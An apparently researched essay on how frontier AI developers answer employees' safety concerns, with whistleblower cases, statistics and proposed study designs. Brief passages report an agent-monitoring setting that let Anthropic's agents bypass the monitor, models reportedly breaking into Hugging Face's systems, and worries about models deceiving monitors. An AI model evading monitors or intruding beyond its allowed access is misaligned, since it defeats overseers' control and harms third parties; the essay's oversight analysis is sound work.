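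| Anthropic, breaches of the RSP | No deadline | No deadline | No promise in the public policy | No promise in the public policy | None mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, survey answer | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Not stated | Escalation if it misses a deadline |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, survey answer from 2025 | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline | Not stated | Not stated |

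## What is known about how AI developers have answered concerns?

No one seems to have published a study of whether feedback affects whether employees at a frontier AI developer raise concerns later. Searches in early December 2026 found no experiments, and no surveys comparing employees who got an answer with employees who didn't. The available evidence is remarks from insiders, interviews with engineers in several industries, and news about people who resigned or went to the press. News stories usually describe the concern at length and quote the company's public statement, but they less often include what anyone inside the company told the employee.

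### What insiders say about their channels

In 2025 AIWI reported that many of the current and former insiders it had interviewed did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected subtle consequences, though not dismissal, for using the official channel. AIWI had also formed a reasonably good impression of at least one company from such conversations. It did not say how many people it had interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may be unusually worried about their employer.

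Employees who don't know about a reporting channel can't have lost trust in its answers. Sending better letters to employees who report concerns would do little for those who don't know about the channel, unless the rest of the staff also heard about the outcomes.

A survey that AIWI opened in 2026 with Coventry University may provide better numbers. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up, the channels people use and how companies evaluate concerns. No results seem to be out yet. Every question is optional, including naming an employer, so AIWI plans to detect impostors partly by asking about trivial details that only insiders would know.

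This anonymity should make people more candid, but it prevents AIWI from following the same employees over time to see whether those who got an answer reported again. Some of the most cautious employees may not take part. On the survey's website, AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many knew which safeguards they wanted, but they lacked the authority and support to introduce them. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally". The researchers use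 the term "compliance theatre" for signalling a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it, which could make staff cynical.

If frontier developers are similar, a good reply from a compliance team would solve only a small part of the problem. But the study covered many kinds of employer, and the researchers still plan to test its findings in a larger survey.

Staff at frontier developers may also have particular reasons to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that self-censorship is a particular concern if employees gain from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. Employees may also worry that talking to outside reviewers would breach their confidentiality agreements, so the paper suggests that management explain exactly what they are allowed to share. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how much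 either matters.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of a frontier developer answering a complaint took place largely in public. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. According to AIWI, he risked losing about $2 million in shares he had already earned, which made up 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He first described his decision publicly on LessWrong, an online forum.

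In May of that year, news broke that OpenAI was pressuring departing employees to sign such agreements or lose their shares. The company quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about serious risks from AI.

OpenAI answered a complaint and acted on it, and people then raised a larger one. The promise may have helped, because former employees had less to lose by criticising the company. If so, it changed how safe it felt to speak up more than whether it seemed worthwhile. But the signatories from Google DeepMind had not been under threat from OpenAI's agreements, and some of the others might have written the letter even if OpenAI had never apologised.

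A general promise can also leave individuals unsure whether it covers them. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five of them had publicly confirmed their release. The others may also be free to speak. A personal letter to each of them would have settled the question more reliably than a public apology.

In another complaint, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment and gave no public answer at the time.

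The open letter reached policymakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions it when discussing whistleblower protections, and California passed SB 53 later that year. Kokotajlo's case may have influenced the law, although AIWI acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

### Two cases at Google

Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, got two contradictory answers about publishing her research on the risks of AI. According to AIWI, a manager approved publication, but executives then blocked it and the company pushed her out. Accounts of such departures differ, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Google has often described its high-profile dismissals as security or academic disputes.

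About 7,000 people signed an open letter about Gebru's dismissal, members of Congress made a formal inquiry, and Google reorganised its AI ethics work. Her colleagues could have learned both that protest gets results and that they shouldn't rely on a manager's approval. At an AI developer, an encouraging answer from someone who can't make the final decision may do more harm than a slower answer from the decision-maker.

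Jack Poulson spent about a month at Google seeking clarification about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was secretly building for China. He then resigned and campaigned against the project, which AIWI says contributed to its cancellation. He may have received answers he found unacceptable, or no real answer. Under a rule like California's, his first monthly update could have arrived about the time he left.

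### Answers that came after a resignation

In autumn 2026 two employees of frontier developers resigned and received unusually prominent public replies. News accounts don't describe either of them filing an internal report, so the cases are better evidence of how the companies answer critics than of how their reporting channels work.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September after four months. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. He was therefore disagreeing about risk, not alleging that someone had broken a rule.

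Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for solving the problem. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

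The statement to CBS would have fitted almost any criticism of the company's safety, much like the generic replies that frustrated clinicians at the UK maternity service. Amodei's response was more specific. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. In an essay published the day before his interview, Amodei argued for controlling the pace of development, but wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Together, the interview and the essay resemble an explained refusal, except that Coxon no longer worked at the company.

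paddo argues that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a hasty verdict, since he published it on the day of the interview, and Amodei had also invited outside evaluators to observe the company. But an employee who wants development to stop may well find agreement about the danger more alarming than reassuring when the company carries on.

The public exchange may have affected other employees. Two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account broadly accurate, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies should slow down. People who see a senior colleague voice a worry openly may conclude that they can too, and Hubinger's reply could have had this effect even without an official answer from Anthropic.

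David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on its safety team for the launches of 12 frontier models. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that finding problems by trial and error guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports.

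Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's explanation for not staying to fight for this. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. If many safety staff are too busy to write proposals for a compliance team to answer, a developer might hear more from them by giving them a quiet week after each launch than by improving its replies.

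OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and listed changes to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. This addressed Robinson's concern about caution, but not his point that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Press statements have to be short, and OpenAI may have said more to Robinson privately, but its public reply gave colleagues who shared his view about hiring neither a decision nor reasons.

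A day before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. According to the Chinese article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI said it had ended their employment because an investigation confirmed that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, objected that whether such a drastic step was justified depended greatly on the type of information.

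These accounts don't show that the three had raised a safety concern, or that their dismissal was connected to Robinson's resignation. But even without proof of retaliation, colleagues can become more careful about speaking up. OpenAI could reduce their uncertainty by explaining, at least internally, how the conduct it punished differs from a legitimate warning.

### Anonymous reports to journalists

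AIWI has also collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies took concerns to journalists anonymously. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. AIWI judges that in each case the company had no internal channel for the concern, or had one that was inadequate or part of the problem. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them, so this is one side's assessment.

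In April 2025, in a case much like the engineer's, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its most important models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of the models instead of the ones it released. Previous testing had revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months of a six-month period, which is a good reason to distrust a shorter one. It would have been useful for management to address this. AIWI's summary records the concern, but not whether anyone first raised it internally or what response they received.

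According to AIWI, members of xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them. Telling these employees the outcome would have meant telling them that nothing would change. The main thing missing was action rather than feedback, although a good explanation might conceivably have satisfied them if xAI had already been dealing with the problem in some other way.

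AIWI also lists a February 2026 report on OpenAI's search for leakers. The company's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen the information that appeared in news articles. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their secrets, but an engineer who knows about such a tool may doubt that an anonymous internal report would stay anonymous, even if the compliance team promises it will.

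### Concerns that led to changes

Besides the anonymous reports, AIWI describes six named whistleblowers, including Kokotajlo, Gebru and Poulson. All six tried internal channels before taking their concerns outside, and every case led to some change at the company.

Shane Jones raised concerns at Microsoft that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He later took them to the US Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft did not withdraw the product but updated some of its safety features. This was a partial success, but the internal channel can't be given sole credit because the outside pressure came before the updates.

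Of the six people who raised concerns, three founded organisations that work on holding AI companies to account, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

An employee who reads about these cases could easily conclude that going public works better than reporting internally. In the belief model, two unanswered reports lowered the engineer's estimate of her chance of success inside the company to 0.33. If she starts with the same open mind about going public and counts AIWI's six cases as six successes, her estimate for going public is 8/10, or 0.80. She would still have to weigh the much more serious personal consequences. But a company that fixes problems without telling anyone would look far less responsive to her than it is.

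Her estimate for going public would also be too high. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases before choosing the 22 in its collection, and a warning that failed is less likely to become well known. Six successes out of six therefore don't show that most public warnings succeed.

A case at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose cloud division develops AI models, shows how a company can act on a complaint and still discourage later ones. In 2021 an employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the Future of Life Institute, she made the accusation public after the company ignored her internal complaints, and the company then fired the manager. Three months later it also dismissed her, for allegedly spreading false information and damaging its reputation, along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case. A vice president who had resigned over the affair denied ignoring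 her complaint. The complaint alleged a crime rather than a problem with a model, but anyone at the company could see that it had fired the manager and then dismissed people who had demanded action.

Successful internal reports are harder to find, partly because nobody has a reason to take them to a journalist. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to investigate reported breaches and to take corrective action when it confirms one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this promise and another that lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The second promise could help the engineer more directly, because she could use it to check whether the group knew that the test had stopped on day six.

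### Whom the public hears from

Most of the people in these cases were dissatisfied with the answers they got internally. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel without success before approaching the press. This is good evidence that people often go to journalists as a last resort, but not that official channels usually fail, because people for whom those channels worked would have had no reason to contact a journalist.

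Ranking companies by their number of public cases can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose one in ten people dissatisfied with the answer to their concern goes public, and nobody else does.

| Company | People who raise a concern | Share satisfied with the answer | Dissatisfied people | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90% | 20 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| C | 2,000 | 90% | 200 | 20 |

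Company C answers concerns as well as company A does, but it has ten times as many public cases and looks twice as bad as company B. The public would hear about a poor answer in all 32 cases, although 87 per cent of people who raised concerns were satisfied. OpenAI's six cases in AIWI's collection may likewise reflect its size or press attention, as well as how it treats concerns.

Secrecy can have the opposite effect, making a company look better than it is. If company B made its staff sign agreements like OpenAI's old ones, and only one in a hundred dissatisfied people went public, it would have one public case and look like the best of the three. Public cases can therefore overstate the share of concerns that companies handle badly while leaving out many people with good reason to complain.

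In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute knew of no new public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic or OpenAI since that summer. This absence is just as hard to interpret, because staff may have had few serious concerns, the companies may have answered their concerns well, or staff may have kept quiet.

The publicity a warning gets also depends on much more than its seriousness. According to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's similar announcement when he left OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got only about a million. Anyone who judged the two companies by the resignations they remembered would give most of the weight to Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months.

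## How far does the evidence carry over to AI developers, and how could they test it?

Public cases are a biased sample of how AI developers treat concerns, so a company that wants to know whether better answers would help has to use evidence from elsewhere. Some of that evidence applies well to concerns about specific flaws that can be fixed. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a flaw in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how changing a single setting let the agents' activity bypass the monitor entirely. An employee who reported such a flaw would be in much the same position as a train conductor who reports a damaged switch, because someone can fix it and tell her so. The evidence applies less well to an employee who thinks next year's models will learn to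 deceive their monitors, because there may be no fix to tell her about yet.

### What is different about an AI developer

Hospital staff mostly report things that have already happened. Concerns at AI developers are often forecasts, and people can disagree about them even after seeing all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations and left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers significantly uncertain. If the engineer hears only that the release is going ahead, she doesn't learn whether she was wrong, and she may never see an event that settles it. Being told only the outcome should therefore do less to keep her speaking up than it would for a nurse, and being told the reasons should do more. The evidence for this is indirect. Newcomers to Stack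 Overflow could test the reasons they were given by asking a better question the same day, but the engineer may wait years to find out whether a reassuring explanation was right.

Feedback probably works less well at AI developers than in hospitals. A ward manager can move the medicines to a bigger room without admitting a mistake, but a concern about a release is usually about a decision by the same executives who will approve the answer. Their explanation may look like a defence of what they already wanted, and the employee who raised the concern has more to fear from them. The closest comparison is the US nuclear regulator, whose experts could object to the agency's own technical positions. Many who did felt punished despite getting formal answers.

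Commercial pressure probably weakens feedback too. Hospitals are also short of money, but a developer can win customers by releasing a model two weeks earlier, and employees who own shares may gain as well. Developers are therefore likely to refuse to act on concerns more often than hospitals do, and their staff are likely to be more suspicious of the reasons given. Nobody has measured either effect. Some employees evidently still speak up despite the pressure. 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. But signing with 393 colleagues is much safer than writing to compliance on your own, so the petition is poor evidence that staff trust the internal channel.

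Secrecy between teams could make feedback more valuable to the reporter. An engineer may never see a fix in another team's code, whereas a train driver could see the new clip in her cab. In the belief model, information helps most where the company acts on reports but staff can't see that it does, as happens with secrecy. Secrecy also limits what the company can put in the message and who else can read it. The railroads struggled to publicise their fixes partly because of confidentiality, so colleagues at an AI developer will probably learn less from a case than the reporter does.

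A detailed answer can also expose the reporter. If only four people can read a test's logs, a notice that a report about those logs led to a new rule gives everyone else a one in four chance of guessing who made the report, or better if one of the four is known for complaining. After some railroad workers faced discipline over their reports, others sent vaguer ones because they feared the details would identify them. In small groups, publishing a detailed outcome may convince people that reporting works but also make them more afraid to do it, so the details should go only to the reporter.

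The last difference is that many people at frontier developers could quickly find another job. They may be less afraid to speak up, because dismissal would hurt them less, or they may give up sooner on a company that doesn't answer. If they give up sooner, a good answer would matter more than it does in a hospital. The websites are the nearest comparison, because people there could leave without losing anything, and clearer refusals kept many of them. But leaving an AI developer can put a lot of money at risk, as it did for Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. There is less evidence on this difference than on the others, and it isn't clear whether it makes a good answer matter more or less.

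### Which concerns the evidence fits

The evidence from other industries is most useful for incidents. When an agent gets around a monitor or a test stops early, reviewers can establish what happened, and the hospital and railroad studies suggest that staff want to hear about the fix. The studies also give developers reason to fix the problem first. Developers would mainly need to adjust for secrecy, because the employee who raised the concern may have to be told about a repair that a nurse would have noticed herself.

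The evidence is patchier for concerns about an alleged breach of a rule. Investigators can check whether the company's framework required ten days of trials, much as they would check a rule in a hospital. But the accused person may be senior and the reporter easy to identify, and the standard questionnaires on employee voice don't cover misconduct. The railroads' experience with discipline is probably the best guide, and it suggests that protecting the reporter matters more than the quality of the letter they receive.

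The evidence is least useful for disagreements about risk, where nearly all the differences above apply at once. The best experiments involved people with little at stake, such as students with ideas for a flyer. The nuclear regulator's experts had a great deal at stake, but the surveys of them are weak. A developer can reasonably infer from both that it should give reasons and stop managers from punishing dissent, but not how many of its engineers would report again as a result.

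### A feedback procedure for the engineer's report

That is still enough to design a procedure worth trying. Suppose the engineer reports the shortened test on Monday 1 March, and the company plans to release the model on 15 March. This time, one of the two specialists who review the logs agrees with her.

| Date | Step | What the engineer hears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Acknowledgement | Compliance has her report and understands that she wants the last four days of trials before the release |
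| 3 March | Who decides | The head of research will decide, and the head of the test will not |
| 5 March | Status update | Two specialists have the logs, and she will hear again on 10 March |
| 10 March | Decision, reasons and dissent | The company won't run the trials because the scores were flat. One specialist disagreed because longer attempts might have scored higher |
| By 12 March | Appeal | Someone outside the release team will consider new evidence or an error in the reasoning |
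| June and September | Check back | Has anyone treated her worse since? Is the new rule on early stops working? |
| Every quarter | Totals for all staff | How many concerns the company received, acted on, refused and answered late |

The acknowledgement restates her request so that she can correct any misunderstanding before someone spends a week on the wrong question. It also shows her that a person has read the report, which the midwives who got generic replies could not tell. In the crowdsourcing data, even a bare rejection was better than no response, which gives this easy step some support.

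The reason for telling employees who will decide on their concern comes from cases such as Timnit Gebru's, where a manager approved her research and executives then blocked it. An engineer who knows that the head of research will decide won't mistake a sympathetic reply from compliance for a promise. She can also object straight away if the head of research has a conflict of interest. No study has tested this practice.

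The status update is mainly to let her hear something before 15 March, while an objection could still change the decision. Compliance should promise only the date of its next message, not of the decision. If the reviewers haven't finished by the release, Compliance should tell her that too.

The best evidence is for giving reasons, and it comes from Stack Overflow and the experiments on refused suggestions. OpenAI did this with outsiders when it released its gpt-oss models, as *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. It asked external assessors to review how it had estimated the worst risks, then explained why it had not adopted some of their recommendations. A company that can explain to outside experts why it rejected their advice can usually do the same for an employee who already has access to the data.

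Reporting the dissent is riskier, because the engineer may become more worried when she learns that a specialist agreed with her, and the specialist may speak less freely next time. The company should therefore ask specialists before naming them. But if it claims that they were unanimous, she could easily learn otherwise and would then have reason to doubt its later letters. An honest account of the disagreement also gives her something specific to check, namely whether the software had cut off the longer attempts.

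The appeal should go to someone who didn't make the decision, and it needs a short deadline so that it can't be used to delay every release. OpenAI already gives some outsiders a route like this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if that isn't enough, directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no clear route to the same committee for employees who disagree with how the company resolved their concern.

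The later checks are meant to find out whether anyone has punished the employee for reporting. Two are better than one, because a single check after a month would miss a poor performance review later in the year. The quarterly totals are for colleagues and should include refusals and late answers, since a notice listing only successes would look like advertising. The company can merge small categories so nobody can work out who reported what. It should also avoid asking the whole staff for concerns until it has enough reviewers to act on them, given what happened to the nurses in Tucker and Singer's trial.

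### Anonymous reporters, secrets and lawyers

An anonymous engineer could go through the same steps if the reporting system gives her a case number and a password. She will see messages only when she logs in, so compliance should tell her at the start when to look for them. She can use the same login to appeal, answer the later checks, and file her next report. That would also let the company count repeat reports without knowing who she is.

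The investigation is more likely than the letter to reveal who she is. If compliance asks the head of the test on 2 March why the trials stopped on day six, he may guess which of four people complained. Reviewers could instead ask for the logs of every dangerous-capability test that quarter. Before they talk to anyone, they could also ask her which details would identify her. Both precautions take time, though, and there are only two weeks before the release.

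Compliance also can't check what an anonymous reporter has permission to see. If the reasons for a decision include confidential test results, it can send her only a general version, unless an outside intermediary confirms that she already has access. She may have to choose between staying anonymous and getting a full explanation. The company should tell her this before she reports, so that she doesn't mistake a vague reply for indifference.

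Confidentiality also limits what a company can tell employees who give their names when they report a concern. The company shouldn't tell the engineer how it disciplined a colleague, describe a security hole that is still open, or reveal results from a project she has no access to. It can nearly always tell her what it decided, who decided it and when. If it has to withhold a reason, it can say that the reason is confidential and that someone independent of the release team has checked it. This explanation is weaker, and it will persuade her only if she trusts the person who checked.

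In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. Sharing that advice too widely can forfeit the protection, so the engineer won't get the lawyer's memo. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and sending test logs to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. If lawyers direct the whole review, its findings may also be privileged, and the company will then hesitate to share even technical reasons. For a disagreement about risk, the company would do better to have the specialists write their findings for management and let the lawyers advise separately.

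### Why one company can hardly test this alone

The obvious test is to assign reporters at random to the old kind of reply or the new procedure and see how many report again. Suppose 30 per cent would do so after the old reply and 45 per cent after the new one. A study with 80 per cent power has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and testing at the 5 per cent level means a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of reporters needed in each group is then roughly

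n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The two groups together need 320 reporters. A company with a hypothetical 60 reporters a year would need more than five years to recruit them, and would then have to wait to see whether the last ones report again. By then the company's models, managers and reporting policy will have changed.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has reason to report again. If only half of them notice another problem, the study takes much longer.

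| Who has reason to report again | Shares the researchers compare | Reporters needed | Years at 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% and 45% | 320 | 5.3 |
| Half, and the researchers know which half | 30% and 45% | 640 | 10.7 |
| Half, and the researchers don't know which half | 15% and 22.5% | 840 | 14 |

Asking people whether they noticed anything would therefore save more than three years, even if their answers are imperfect. A company that stopped after two years, with 60 reporters in each group, could reliably detect only a very large effect, a rise from 30 to about 55 per cent. If it found no effect, it might wrongly conclude that feedback doesn't work.

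Engineers could also compare replies, and someone who got one line might be more annoyed after learning that a colleague got two pages. That would make the new procedure look better than it is. The company couldn't withhold answers the law requires, such as California's monthly updates, so it could test only the effect of adding to them.

### Studies that could work

A company could introduce the procedure in a few teams at a time, in random order. Three teams might start in January, three more in April, and so on until all of them have it. Each quarter, researchers would compare teams that have the procedure with teams still waiting for it. This helps separate the procedure's effect from the effects of events that touch the whole company. Korbak and colleagues believe their dismissal made former coworkers afraid to speak. If they are right, a study at OpenAI that only compared September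 with November could have found employees speaking up less after a new procedure, even if the procedure had helped.

This design doesn't solve the shortage of formal reports, so the company should also ask everyone in those teams whether something had worried them that quarter and whether they had raised it with anyone. In a company of 2,000 people, if a fifth had noticed something, the survey would produce 400 useful answers a quarter, compared with 15 formal reporters. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who spoke up takes about 770 answers, and somewhat more because people in the same team tend to give similar answers. Allowing for people who don't reply, a year or two might be enough. However, the study would then rely on self-reports, and Noort and colleagues' participants couldn't always report correctly what they had done minutes earlier.

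Scenario experiments are quicker. Researchers could describe the shortened test to staff at AI developers and randomly assign each person one of four responses: silence, "reviewed and closed", a refusal with reasons, or a refusal with reasons and a way to reopen the decision. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two responses, about the difference King found between a good letter and none, they would need roughly 98 people per group, or about 390 in total. One large developer could run this experiment in a month.

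The experiment should also include a task, because what King's students said they would do barely predicted what they did. Participants could review a second test log with a real fault hidden in it and have a chance to report the fault to whoever had answered them. Even then, nobody would face an angry manager, so a scenario can help a company choose how to word a refusal but won't show whether people feel safe speaking up.

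Pooling reports across companies is the only practical way to study actual repeat reporting. Five developers with 60 reporters each a year could recruit 320 in about 13 months. Each company should assign the replies at random among its own reporters, so researchers never have to compare an Anthropic employee with a Google one. It would then need to give an independent researcher only four numbers, the counts of people in each group who did and didn't report again. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a concern, which won't be easy because OpenAI alone has two categories with different promises.

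None of these designs reaches people who have left, and only the surveys reach people who held a concern back. An anonymous survey could cover both groups, with separate questions for people whose requests the company refused. It could ask those who raised a concern what response they got and what they did about the next problem, and ask those who didn't what stopped them. The answers would show whether people hold back mainly because they are afraid or because they expect no change, which a company needs to know before it spends much on better feedback letters. They wouldn't prove that feedback affected whether people spoke up.

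### Could the embedded evaluators collect the data?

The outside evaluators who began working inside frontier developers in 2026 could be good people to run a survey on speaking up. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites earlier work suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't shared with upper management. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, so they would gain nothing from flattering results. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March. In July and August, METR spent six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research, investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will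 publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an arrangement with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

However, their agreed scope is a poor fit, at least at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce has six weeks to review alignment evaluations, and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. If 60 people a year report concerns, about 20 would do so during Apollo's four months and seven during Transluce's six weeks. Neither could follow enough of them to learn anything about repeat reporting.

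The rules for talking to staff are a bigger obstacle than the time. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Still, the engineer could hardly use this route to say in confidence that she is afraid of her manager.

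Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also prevent it from publishing information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule may be sensible for a claim about a training run, which Apollo can check against the data, but it works badly for a finding such as a third of staff having held back a concern, because the only evidence is what staff say. If OpenAI refused to confirm such a finding, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it probably couldn't publish the figure.

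Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks more promising, because the access is broader and METR has interviewed Anthropic's staff before. Anthropic did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November report, but its stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. That gives it little reason to redact the share of employees who got an answer within a month, which wouldn't help a competitor train a model. METR would probably need help from researchers who study employees, since its expertise is in evaluating models.

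Even broad access may not include records of how the company handled employees' reports. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as a senior alignment researcher or an employee who does similar risk assessments. Those employees can see training data and monitoring logs but normally not the compliance team's case files. The agreement would have to add those files, or at least a list, with names removed, showing when each report arrived, what the company decided and when it answered.

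Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators interview technical staff about whether today's alignment methods will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. Evaluators could also ask whether each person has raised any doubts with someone who could act on them. If 40 of 100 researchers had serious doubts and only 10 had raised them, the company could estimate how much concern its reporting figures miss. Repeating the questions every quarter would show whether the share of researchers with doubts who raise them changes after the company begins to explain its decisions.

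The engineer would also need to know that she is allowed to answer. In their letter, Korbak and two colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for working with outsiders while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was METR's technical contact. The letter is one side's account, and OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. But a colleague who has read both accounts may well decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. Before a survey starts, the company should state in writing which questions staff may answer, promise not to ask who said what, and let the evaluators publish the totals without its confirmation. Transluce could already ask OpenAI for permission to run such a survey, because its terms let it request more access and publish whether OpenAI agreed.
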